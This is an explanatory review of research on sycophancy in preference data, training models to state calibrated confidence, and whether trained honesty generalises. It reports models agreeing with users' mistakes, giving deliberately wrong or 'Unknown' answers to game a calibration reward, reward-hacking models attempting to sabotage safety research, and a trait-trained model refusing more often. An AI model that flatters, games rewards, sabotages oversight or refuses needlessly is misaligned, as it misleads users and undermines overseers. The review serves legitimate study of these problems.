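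In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared a response that agreed with the user's mistake to one that corrected it. To make the agreeing response as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored it higher than a bare correction like "that doesn't seem right to me" 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

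Crowdworkers without internet access compared the agreeing responses with the explained corrections. They too usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them had stated the belief themselves, so those who chose the agreeing response probably found it convincing rather than flattering. Better fact-checking would help with that error, but asking raters to value candour would not.

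Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, accepting a suggested answer and repeating a user's misattribution. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating misattributions and tailoring feedback to the user's tastes both became more common. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training contributed, and that the reward model did not penalise sycophancy strongly enough to remove it.

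### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), addresses the blind spot by judging the user's claims before grading the response. Its grader, a language model, first labels each claim the user makes, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the response on a seven-point scale of agreeability, from strong challenge to explicit validation.

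Fixed rules classify each response by whether the user's claim is valid and how strongly the response challenges it. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism, a reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as inappropriate agreement, even though it never tells the user they are right.

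The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92.0% of 299 responses, and that of an expert panel on 92.9% of 99 others. In every mismatch in the larger set, the grader flagged a response that the researchers' majority did not, so it overcounts somewhat. These checks do not cover the seven-step scale, which is less reliable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade the same pairs, any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that they tied, only 54–61% of the time, but all three found the same overall direction in every dataset.

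The team graded 41,783 instances from three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better response. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other response, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement alone.

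| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and falls largely where agreement is appropriate. The figures in the last column are small partly because in most pairs either both responses agree inappropriately or neither does. In HH-RLHF, only about 15% of pairs contain exactly one inappropriately agreeing response. Raters chose that response in 58% of such pairs, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The 58% is close to the 62% preference that training amplified in the muscle example, so HH-RLHF and Chatbot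 Arena give more cause for concern than the overall gaps suggest.

Some of the preference for agreement may be a dislike of unfair contradiction. When one response in a Chatbot Arena pair wrongly challenged a valid claim and the other did not, voters rejected the challenge about 74% of the time. They punished unwarranted pushback much more consistently than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. Disliking unwarranted pushback is sound, but a reward model could learn from it that contradicting users is generally bad.

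The preference for agreeable responses also varies with the type of claim. HH-RLHF fits the researchers' summary well, with a gap of +14.5 points on valid factual claims and +3.4 on invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Chatbot Arena doesn't fit it, because the gap was +14.2 on valid factual claims but +23.4 on invalid moral ones, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. Arena voters clearly preferred the softer response where firmness might be needed, but they didn't necessarily want the model to endorse bad behaviour, since choosing a gentle correction over a blunt one also adds to the gap. In Community Alignment the gap was +4.1 on valid factual claims and −2.3 on invalid moral ones, so annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the user's moral claim was invalid.

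### How developers ask the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that annotators' roles help explain why HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote their own requests and could pick whichever response they liked. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, which may have led its annotators to weigh responses more deliberately.

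Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with this. However, in the mixed pairs, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who only imagined being the user, chose inappropriate agreement slightly more often than Arena's voters did, which doesn't fit the conjecture.

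The datasets also differ in what users wrote. Factual claims appear in 92% of HH-RLHF examples and 59% of Community Alignment examples, while users' beliefs about themselves appear in 13% and 37%, respectively. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who signal that they don't want disagreement, and the gap there varied with such signals. When Arena users made valid claims, it was +21.8 points if they seemed closed to criticism and +13.4 if they invited it. When they invited criticism of an invalid claim, it was −3.5 points.

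Community Alignment's gap was also small in its English-language portion, at +0.7 points, so language does not explain it. Its annotators in the United States still showed the bias on invalid factual claims, with a gap of +10.1 points, although this rests on only 375 comparisons. Separating the effect of the question from that of the material would require giving the same pairs to raters under different instructions. The Meta team did not do this, and did not train a model on any of the three datasets to see what it would learn.

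### Rubrics for automated judges

Many developers replace some human ratings with scores from a language model that judges responses against a written rubric. This removes the human rater's vanity and fatigue, but whoever writes the rubric can unintentionally build in a preference for agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each value, using a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Several of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Some also discouraged hedging. The supportiveness rubric favoured responses that avoided expressing doubt that might undermine the user's confidence, which is close to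 an instruction to be badly calibrated.

Each value also had an opposite rubric, which typically rewarded accuracy and correction. The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, with each rubric, using a judge model's scores under that rubric as the reward. After 1,000 steps, they tested each copy on more than 3,000 messages from invented users who pressed the model to accept a doubtful claim.

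Models trained with the value rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The difference grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and had not levelled off by the end.

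A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%, so the value rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by only about 2 points over ordinary judging. The same paper found a larger effect, about 7 points, from placing a user's profile before the question, without any training. The researchers had also chosen the values to produce an effect. They had a language model estimate which of some 3,600 labels would make a judge favour sycophantic responses, and drew the 20 from the top of the list. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the difference was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as clinical precision and realistic expectations.

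The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree with users, but it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial training. The result is still encouraging, because a developer can read a rubric and delete the sentence that penalises correction, which nobody can do with the preferences of ten thousand voters.

### Agreement from neutral data

Preference data can also make a model sycophantic when neither the raters nor the rubric favours agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked each version 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately. The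 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference tuning. The rate stayed about the same through the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. No judge compared these responses, on the assumption that the larger model's would usually be better. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a varied pool of models and picked the winner.

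Blank and colleagues looked for sycophancy in the OLMo data and found almost none. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the chosen response did not give in to a mistaken user in any of them. Chosen responses agreed with the user's stance 5.9% of the time and rejected ones 6.4%. When just one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. By this measure, the OLMo data discourages agreement with falsehoods far more strongly than any of the three human datasets.

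The researchers trace the effect to the models that wrote the responses. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for a response y is

log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write y. Training on this reward moves the student towards whatever C does more than R. In this case C was better at answering questions, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. The student picked up both tendencies, although almost none of its training examples contained a challenge of that kind.

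Swapping the labels gave the clearest evidence. On the pairs from the two Qwen models, a student trained with the original labels gave way 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues made the small model's responses the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of models, and the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation among the students. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast with the weaker model matters.

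Deleting the worst examples did not make the student less sycophantic, even when the team discarded the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs. They had ranked the pairs with a method that removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work. A random selection of 75,000 pairs, less than a third of the dataset, produced the full effect. Drawing responses from many models worked better. Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a varied pool, became slightly less sycophantic during preference tuning. When the researchers replaced the responses in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

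The test counts every switch from a right answer to a wrong one as sycophancy, even when the challenge cites a textbook or an expert. A student that switches 0.6% of the time may simply be stubborn, as Claude Opus 5 appeared to be in the experiment with reliable sources. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the mechanism may be weaker or stronger in larger models.

No person chose between the responses in OLMo 3's preference data, yet preference tuning more than doubled the rate at which the model gave way to users. Human preferences may have influenced the data earlier, through the training of the Qwen models. Even so, a rise in sycophancy after preference tuning, including in older studies, does not by itself show that raters rewarded flattery. The human preferences in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena lean mildly toward flattery, but human feedback is too broad an explanation for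 why assistants are sycophantic. Even with perfectly candid raters, a developer would need to measure how readily the models writing the responses give way to users.

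## Experiments that train models to state calibrated confidence

Human ratings and model-written comparisons apply to whole responses, so neither gives a model direct feedback on how confident it should be. Since 2025, several teams have trained small open models with rewards that do score confidence. Their work follows from an older finding about GPT-4 that people often cite as evidence that alignment training destroys calibration.

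### GPT-4 before and after post-training

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions with its accuracy. The two matched closely before post-training and clearly less well afterwards.

One objection to reading this as a loss of calibration is that a base model's token probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, whereas an assistant's describe what it will say. Suppose that, given the information in a model, answer A is 80% likely to be correct and answer B is 20% likely. A user who wants one answer is better served by a model that always says A than by one that says B 20% of the time.

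The optimisation formula for RLHF shows how large this effect can be. If right answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, A receives 0.6 more than B on average. At β = 4, training multiplies A's initial odds of 4 to 1 by e^2.4, or about 11, which raises the probability of the token for A from 80% to 98%. An evaluator who reads the 98% as confidence will call the model overconfident, although training has only made it choose the more likely answer more often. The original 80% may still be recoverable by asking the model for it.

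The same pattern appears with open-ended answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while post-trained models were often overconfident.

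Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation. If a base model's 70% answers were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by giving its most likely answers less probability. This correction is easy, so training on prediction should already have made it. The argument holds only if the model can predict its probable answer before it writes the first word. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition, and base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

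The explanation also depends on the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same logarithmic score as text prediction, but preference tuning does not. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated, while the version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation was poorly calibrated. This suggests that particular objectives damage calibration, rather than post-training in general. But the objection about GPT-4 applies here too, since a model that gives its best answer 50 times out of 50 counts as 100% confident.

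Post-training does not always worsen calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 and found that the post-trained ones had lower ECE and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This held across model sizes and for all three of the study's confidence measures. The claim that base models are calibrated and assistants are not therefore holds only for some model families under some measures.

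### Asking for a percentage

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether assistants could state their confidence when their answers no longer reflected it. They put trivia, school science and common-misconception questions to five assistants, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Most of these models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated confidence by asking each question ten times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared. They compared this frequency with the confidence the model stated as a percentage when asked. They also tried asking for four guesses with a percentage for each.

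| Model and source of confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, science | ECE, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, repeated answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated percentage | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, percentages for four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, repeated answers | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Claude 1, stated percentage | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |

GPT-4's stated percentages were better calibrated than its repeated answers on all three sets, and asking for four guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets. Claude 1 was a partial exception, with worse stated percentages on science. Reasoning step by step before giving a percentage did not help. Tian and colleagues gave none of these models extra training for the task, so the result supports the objection that RLHF had left a usable estimate of uncertainty in place, at least in the GPT models.

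How useful a model's stated confidence is depends on the questions. On science questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) fell by three quarters when it gave four guesses, because its stated percentages were lower and so closer to its actual accuracy on average. But those percentages were no better than the frequency of repeated answers at showing a user which answers to distrust. On questions about misconceptions, stated percentages both reduced calibration error and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

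A developer can also correct a model's confidence without changing its weights. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07 using Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller base model. Such corrections take little compute, but because the weights stay the same, they are no evidence that the model itself has learned to state accurate confidence.

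### Training on a Brier reward

Damani and colleagues tried to train a model directly to state calibrated confidence. They added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the confidence it actually has. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence as a percentage.

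They compared it with the untrained model and with one trained on correctness alone. They also compared it with a setup in which a second model learned to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right scores 0.5. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

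| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and had an ECE of 0.37, the same error it would have had by stating 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier penalty removed nearly all of that error with almost no loss of accuracy. A second experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result: ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.26 with correctness alone.

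The improvement is less impressive by the Brier score. On HotpotQA, the trained model scored 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence in every answer would score about 0.24. The correctness-trained model scored 0.37, so most of the gain over it came from no longer claiming near-certainty, and a smaller part came from distinguishing doubtful answers from sound ones.

Damani and colleagues checked whether the gain came from the reward or just from the instruction to analyse uncertainty. The same instruction reduced the correctness-trained model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-trained model's. On the unfamiliar tasks it rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Most of the effect was therefore in the weights, as it must be if calibration is to be a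 disposition of the model.

The model was less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, with a large ECE of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The researchers sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence for each distinct answer. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA, as it should be, but often well above that on other tasks.

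They suggest three reasons why the calibration carried over at all. Written analysis may help the model detect its own uncertainty, or the constant change in accuracy during training may force it to keep adjusting its confidence. The model may also use the same internal representations for solving a problem and for judging the solution. The test without the analysis partly supports the first suggestion, but they did not test the other two.

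### A reward that carried over and one that did not

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, argue that right-or-wrong labels are too coarse for teaching confidence, and replace them with a measure of how much the model's own answers vary. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers each training question several times. A program converts the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and calculates how widely they are spread. Answers that all mean the same thing give a low score.
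2. A standard statistical fit on separate questions with known answers converts the score into a probability of being wrong.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for stating a probability close to that target. The reward is 1 minus the difference between the two, and differences below 0.05 all earn the same.

The method needs repeated sampling only during training, and the trained model produces its estimate in a single attempt. Jenane and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 trivia-style questions, then tested it on more questions of the same kind and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training. They also trained a version with a Brier reward.

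| Version | Trivia ECE | Trivia AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, brief reasoning first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The second row is the fairer baseline, because both trained versions reasoned briefly before giving a number. The entropy-based reward reduced ECE from that baseline's 0.34 to 0.07 on trivia and from 0.22 to 0.03 on mathematics. The Brier reward halved ECE on trivia but raised it by 0.11 on mathematics.

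Jenane and colleagues do not explain this difference. By AUROC, the two trained versions were equally good at ranking their mathematics answers from doubtful to sure, so they differed in the confidence values they assigned. One possible reason is that the Brier-trained version learned how often it was wrong about trivia and applied roughly the same error rate to mathematics. The entropy-trained version learned to estimate how consistent its own answers would be, and what it learned may hold in both subjects. Testing this would require comparing average confidence with accuracy on the mathematics problems, a comparison the paper does not report. The paper also covers only one model and one unfamiliar task, so the figure of 0.03 could be partly due to chance.

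Jenane and colleagues generated the answers beforehand and trained only the confidence estimate, by adjusting a small set of added weights, whereas Damani and colleagues trained the whole model to answer and to judge its answers at the same time. Because the methods differ, the failure Jenane and colleagues found is not a failed replication of Damani and colleagues.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, come closer to a replication. They trained three models on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward and tested them on six sets of factual and reasoning questions:

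| Model | ECE before | ECE, correctness only | ECE, with Brier penalty | AUROC before | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

ECE on unfamiliar questions fell by at least a third in every model, so the calibration gains from the Brier reward can extend to new tasks. The Brier penalty prevented the loss of discrimination that correctness-only training caused, but AUROC hardly rose above its starting level. After training, Qwen2.5-7B stated much lower confidence, but that confidence was still barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues had found a larger AUROC gain on unfamiliar tasks after training on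 HotpotQA, from 0.54 to 0.68. Lee and Lee also trained on HotpotQA but used a different mix of tests, and AUROC reached only 0.57.

This distinction matters for judging whether training teaches a model to follow the evidence. A model that has learned to say 60% where it used to say 95% will have a much lower expected calibration error on hard questions, but if it says 60% about nearly everything, it has only learned to sound more cautious.

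Lee and Lee propose a further change, in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls with the squared difference between the two confidences. This lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions to between 0.16 and 0.19 in the three models and recovered some of the accuracy lost to the plain Brier penalty.

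With the extra terms, a model no longer earns the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly. If both terms had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating 48%. Smaller weights shrink the understatement but don't remove it. Lowering stated confidence will help on unfamiliar questions, where these models are overconfident, but would do harm where their confidence is already accurate.

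### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

A badly balanced reward can encourage deliberately wrong answers. Damani and colleagues warned of this but gave no clear evidence of it on ordinary datasets. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with ordinary questions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They compared more than a dozen rewards on models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them.

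| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When trained on the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correct answers, the model stopped answering correctly. In some runs it wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Adding a correctness reward but doubling the penalty, which favors giving up when the chance of success is below 50%, reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic penalty, which favors giving up even at somewhat higher chances of success, reduced accuracy further. The correctness reward with a single Brier penalty, which Damani and colleagues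 had proved safe, left accuracy roughly unchanged.

The theory predicts which behavior maximizes reward, but a model may not discover that behavior. On the hard questions of one mathematics set, the model was right only about a third of the time, so the doubled penalty should have made it worthwhile to give up, yet the model's accuracy did not change. On a harder set, the same reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every level. Tan and colleagues leave open why the outcomes differed.

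They also show that different safe rewards can leave different errors. Some penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on them tended to be less overconfident. Models rewarded for correctness alone were the most overconfident. This trend held for the three models on most of the datasets, with one exception that the paper attributes to badly formatted answers. A developer building a medical tool could choose a reward that favours underconfidence.

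### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Rewarding a model for agreeing with users might damage its calibration, even on questions where no user gives an opinion. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, from April 2026, tested this on Qwen3-8B. In the training prompts, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether the model agreed. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for anything in between, with up to 0.5 more for words such as "definitely". Training ran for 750 steps. A control version received supervised training on the same 3,000 questions with their correct answers.

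The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, physics, history and moral scenarios, none of which included a user's opinion. It measured the model's confidence from the token probabilities of the four options.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Neutral control | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
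| Rewarded for agreement | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The agreement-trained version had the highest error, but its interval overlaps almost entirely with the other two. Its error was about half a percentage point higher than the neutral control's. If the two were equally well calibrated, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The comparison with the original model is also inconclusive (p = 0.38). The paper reports that the effect is not statistically significant, so it did not find the collapse its title describes.

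The experiment also does not show that such training leaves calibration unharmed. The paper does not report how often the model agreed with wrong suggestions afterwards, so the training may not have made it sycophantic. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that the experimenter inspected. The paper estimates that detecting an effect of this size would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, a stronger reward, or both.

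The control is also weak because it used supervised training, while the agreement version used reinforcement learning. Even a clear difference could have come from the training method or from the bonus for confident words. A better control would use the same reinforcement learning with a reward unrelated to the user's view, and a better report would show both agreement and calibration at several points in training. If agreement rose steeply while calibration on neutral questions stayed flat, that would show that a model can learn to defer to users without becoming less calibrated on questions they have no opinion on.

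### Questions without a user who disagrees

Damani and colleagues, Jenane and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Lee and Lee all tested their models on isolated questions with known answers. None tested how a trained model responds when a user disagrees with it. Their results therefore can't show whether a trained model's stated confidence of 70% would stay at 70% after a user replies, without giving a reason, that the answer looks wrong.

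The prompts also required a percentage in a fixed format, and these experiments did not test whether the trained models hedge more sensibly in ordinary prose. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the training might carry over to conversation more or less readily in larger ones.

An evaluator could check much of this with existing models, without any new training. They could ask the Brier-trained model and the correctness-trained model the same questions twice, once plainly and once with a user's unsupported wrong answer attached, and compare how much each model's stated confidence changes.

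## Experiments on whether trained honesty carries over to new situations

Because a Brier reward needs an answer key, a developer who wants honest replies about medical worries or business plans has to instead reward honesty as a general trait and hope that it carries over to new situations. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tested whether this works. Most of their tests measured behavior, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

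### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The experiments grew out of a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice and deceive people in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a related experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began trying to sabotage safety research.

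One explanation is the persona account, Marks and colleagues' view that a base model can simulate many characters. Training the model to act in a certain way should raise the probability of every character who would act that way. Someone who quietly puts security holes in a client's software is probably dishonest about other things, so training a model to do this should make it deceive people in other situations too. Wang and colleagues found some support for this account. They identified patterns of internal activity in models that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening those patterns made misbehaviour more common across a wide range of tasks.

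If the account is right, training a model to be honest in one setting should also make it more honest in others, and should strengthen other good traits. But the trained traits should weaken whenever the context makes a different character more likely, such as when a prompt reads like the start of a thriller.

The account gives less reason to expect better calibration. A sincere witness who is 95% sure but right 70% of the time is honest but badly calibrated. Making an honest character more likely could bring a model's stated confidence closer to its internal estimate where the two differ, but it would not correct the estimate.

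### Fifteen traits and a rubric for each conversation

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in this way. They defined fifteen traits and had a language model write conversations that tested each trait, across twelve domains such as health, law and engineering. They steered the model towards difficult cases, where interests conflict or the facts are uncertain, and where neither a refusal nor a generically helpful reply is good enough.

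| Area | What the traits reward |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports; making assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections visible |
| Oversight | Accepting correction and shutdown; respecting the rules that make a task legitimate; taking initiative only in steps that people can review and reverse |
| Risk | Planning for hazards early; allowing for delayed effects and keeping options open |
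| Other people | Protecting the weaker party; preferring open criteria to prestige; applying standards that would seem fair if the parties swapped places; helping without harm or coercion |
| Manner of helping | Reading the user's situation correctly; staying calm and firm in a conflict; fitting much practical value into little space; exploring different options before settling on one |

The two knowledge traits, which the researchers call truthfulness and metacognitive transparency, are the closest to calibration. Firmness in a conflict is relevant to sycophancy because its definition rules out both giving in and escalating.

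Each conversation has its own rubric, which lists what a good reply should do and what it should avoid. In one example, a user writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. Under the rubric, the model should retract the claim clearly, avoid invented citations and unsupported precision, and summarise the evidence for Crohn's disease separately from the evidence for ulcerative colitis. A cautious tone alone would not be enough, because the evidence for ulcerative colitis is stronger and a reply that hedged every sentence equally would not show that difference.

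These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was a standard mix. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mix. Any consistent difference between the two models should therefore come from these conversations.

### How far the gains travelled

On new conversations testing seven of the fifteen traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. A more telling test used 53 evaluations that researchers had built independently of the trait data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations, which Jagadeesh and colleagues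 do not name. Their error bars cover variation among test samples but not among repeated training runs, so some of the differences might not recur if they trained the models again.

The researchers trained further models to test whether the gains came from overlap between the training topics and the tests. When the trait conversations covered only health, the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. It did significantly worse on one. On coding tasks that have no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers instead removed all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health tests.

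They also trained on the same conversations but had the grader reward generic helpfulness and compliance with instructions. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait reward had significantly improved results on seven. The gains therefore depended on what the grader rewarded, not just on practice with difficult conversations.

Honesty may not be the only thing that spread, because the trait-trained model also refused more often. Its refusal rate was 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. To separate refusals from better answers, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores only where both models had answered. The trait-trained model was still ahead on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average. However, seven of those tests used the trait conversations, where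 the average gain was 0.20. On the 13 outside tests it was 0.06, and it varied a great deal:

| Outside test | Gain where both models answered |
|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | +0.218 |
| Medical questions | +0.078 |
| Avoiding deceptive use of tools | +0.072 |
| Avoiding deception in multimodal tasks | +0.011 |
| Avoiding scheming | +0.002 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | −0.003 |

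Any substantial gain in scheming, multimodal deception or deceptive reasoning must therefore have come from cases where at least one model refused. Refusing can be the honest choice, but it gives the user no information about how likely a claim is to be true. The coding result is harder to attribute to caution, since the trait-trained model refused those tasks less often than the baseline.

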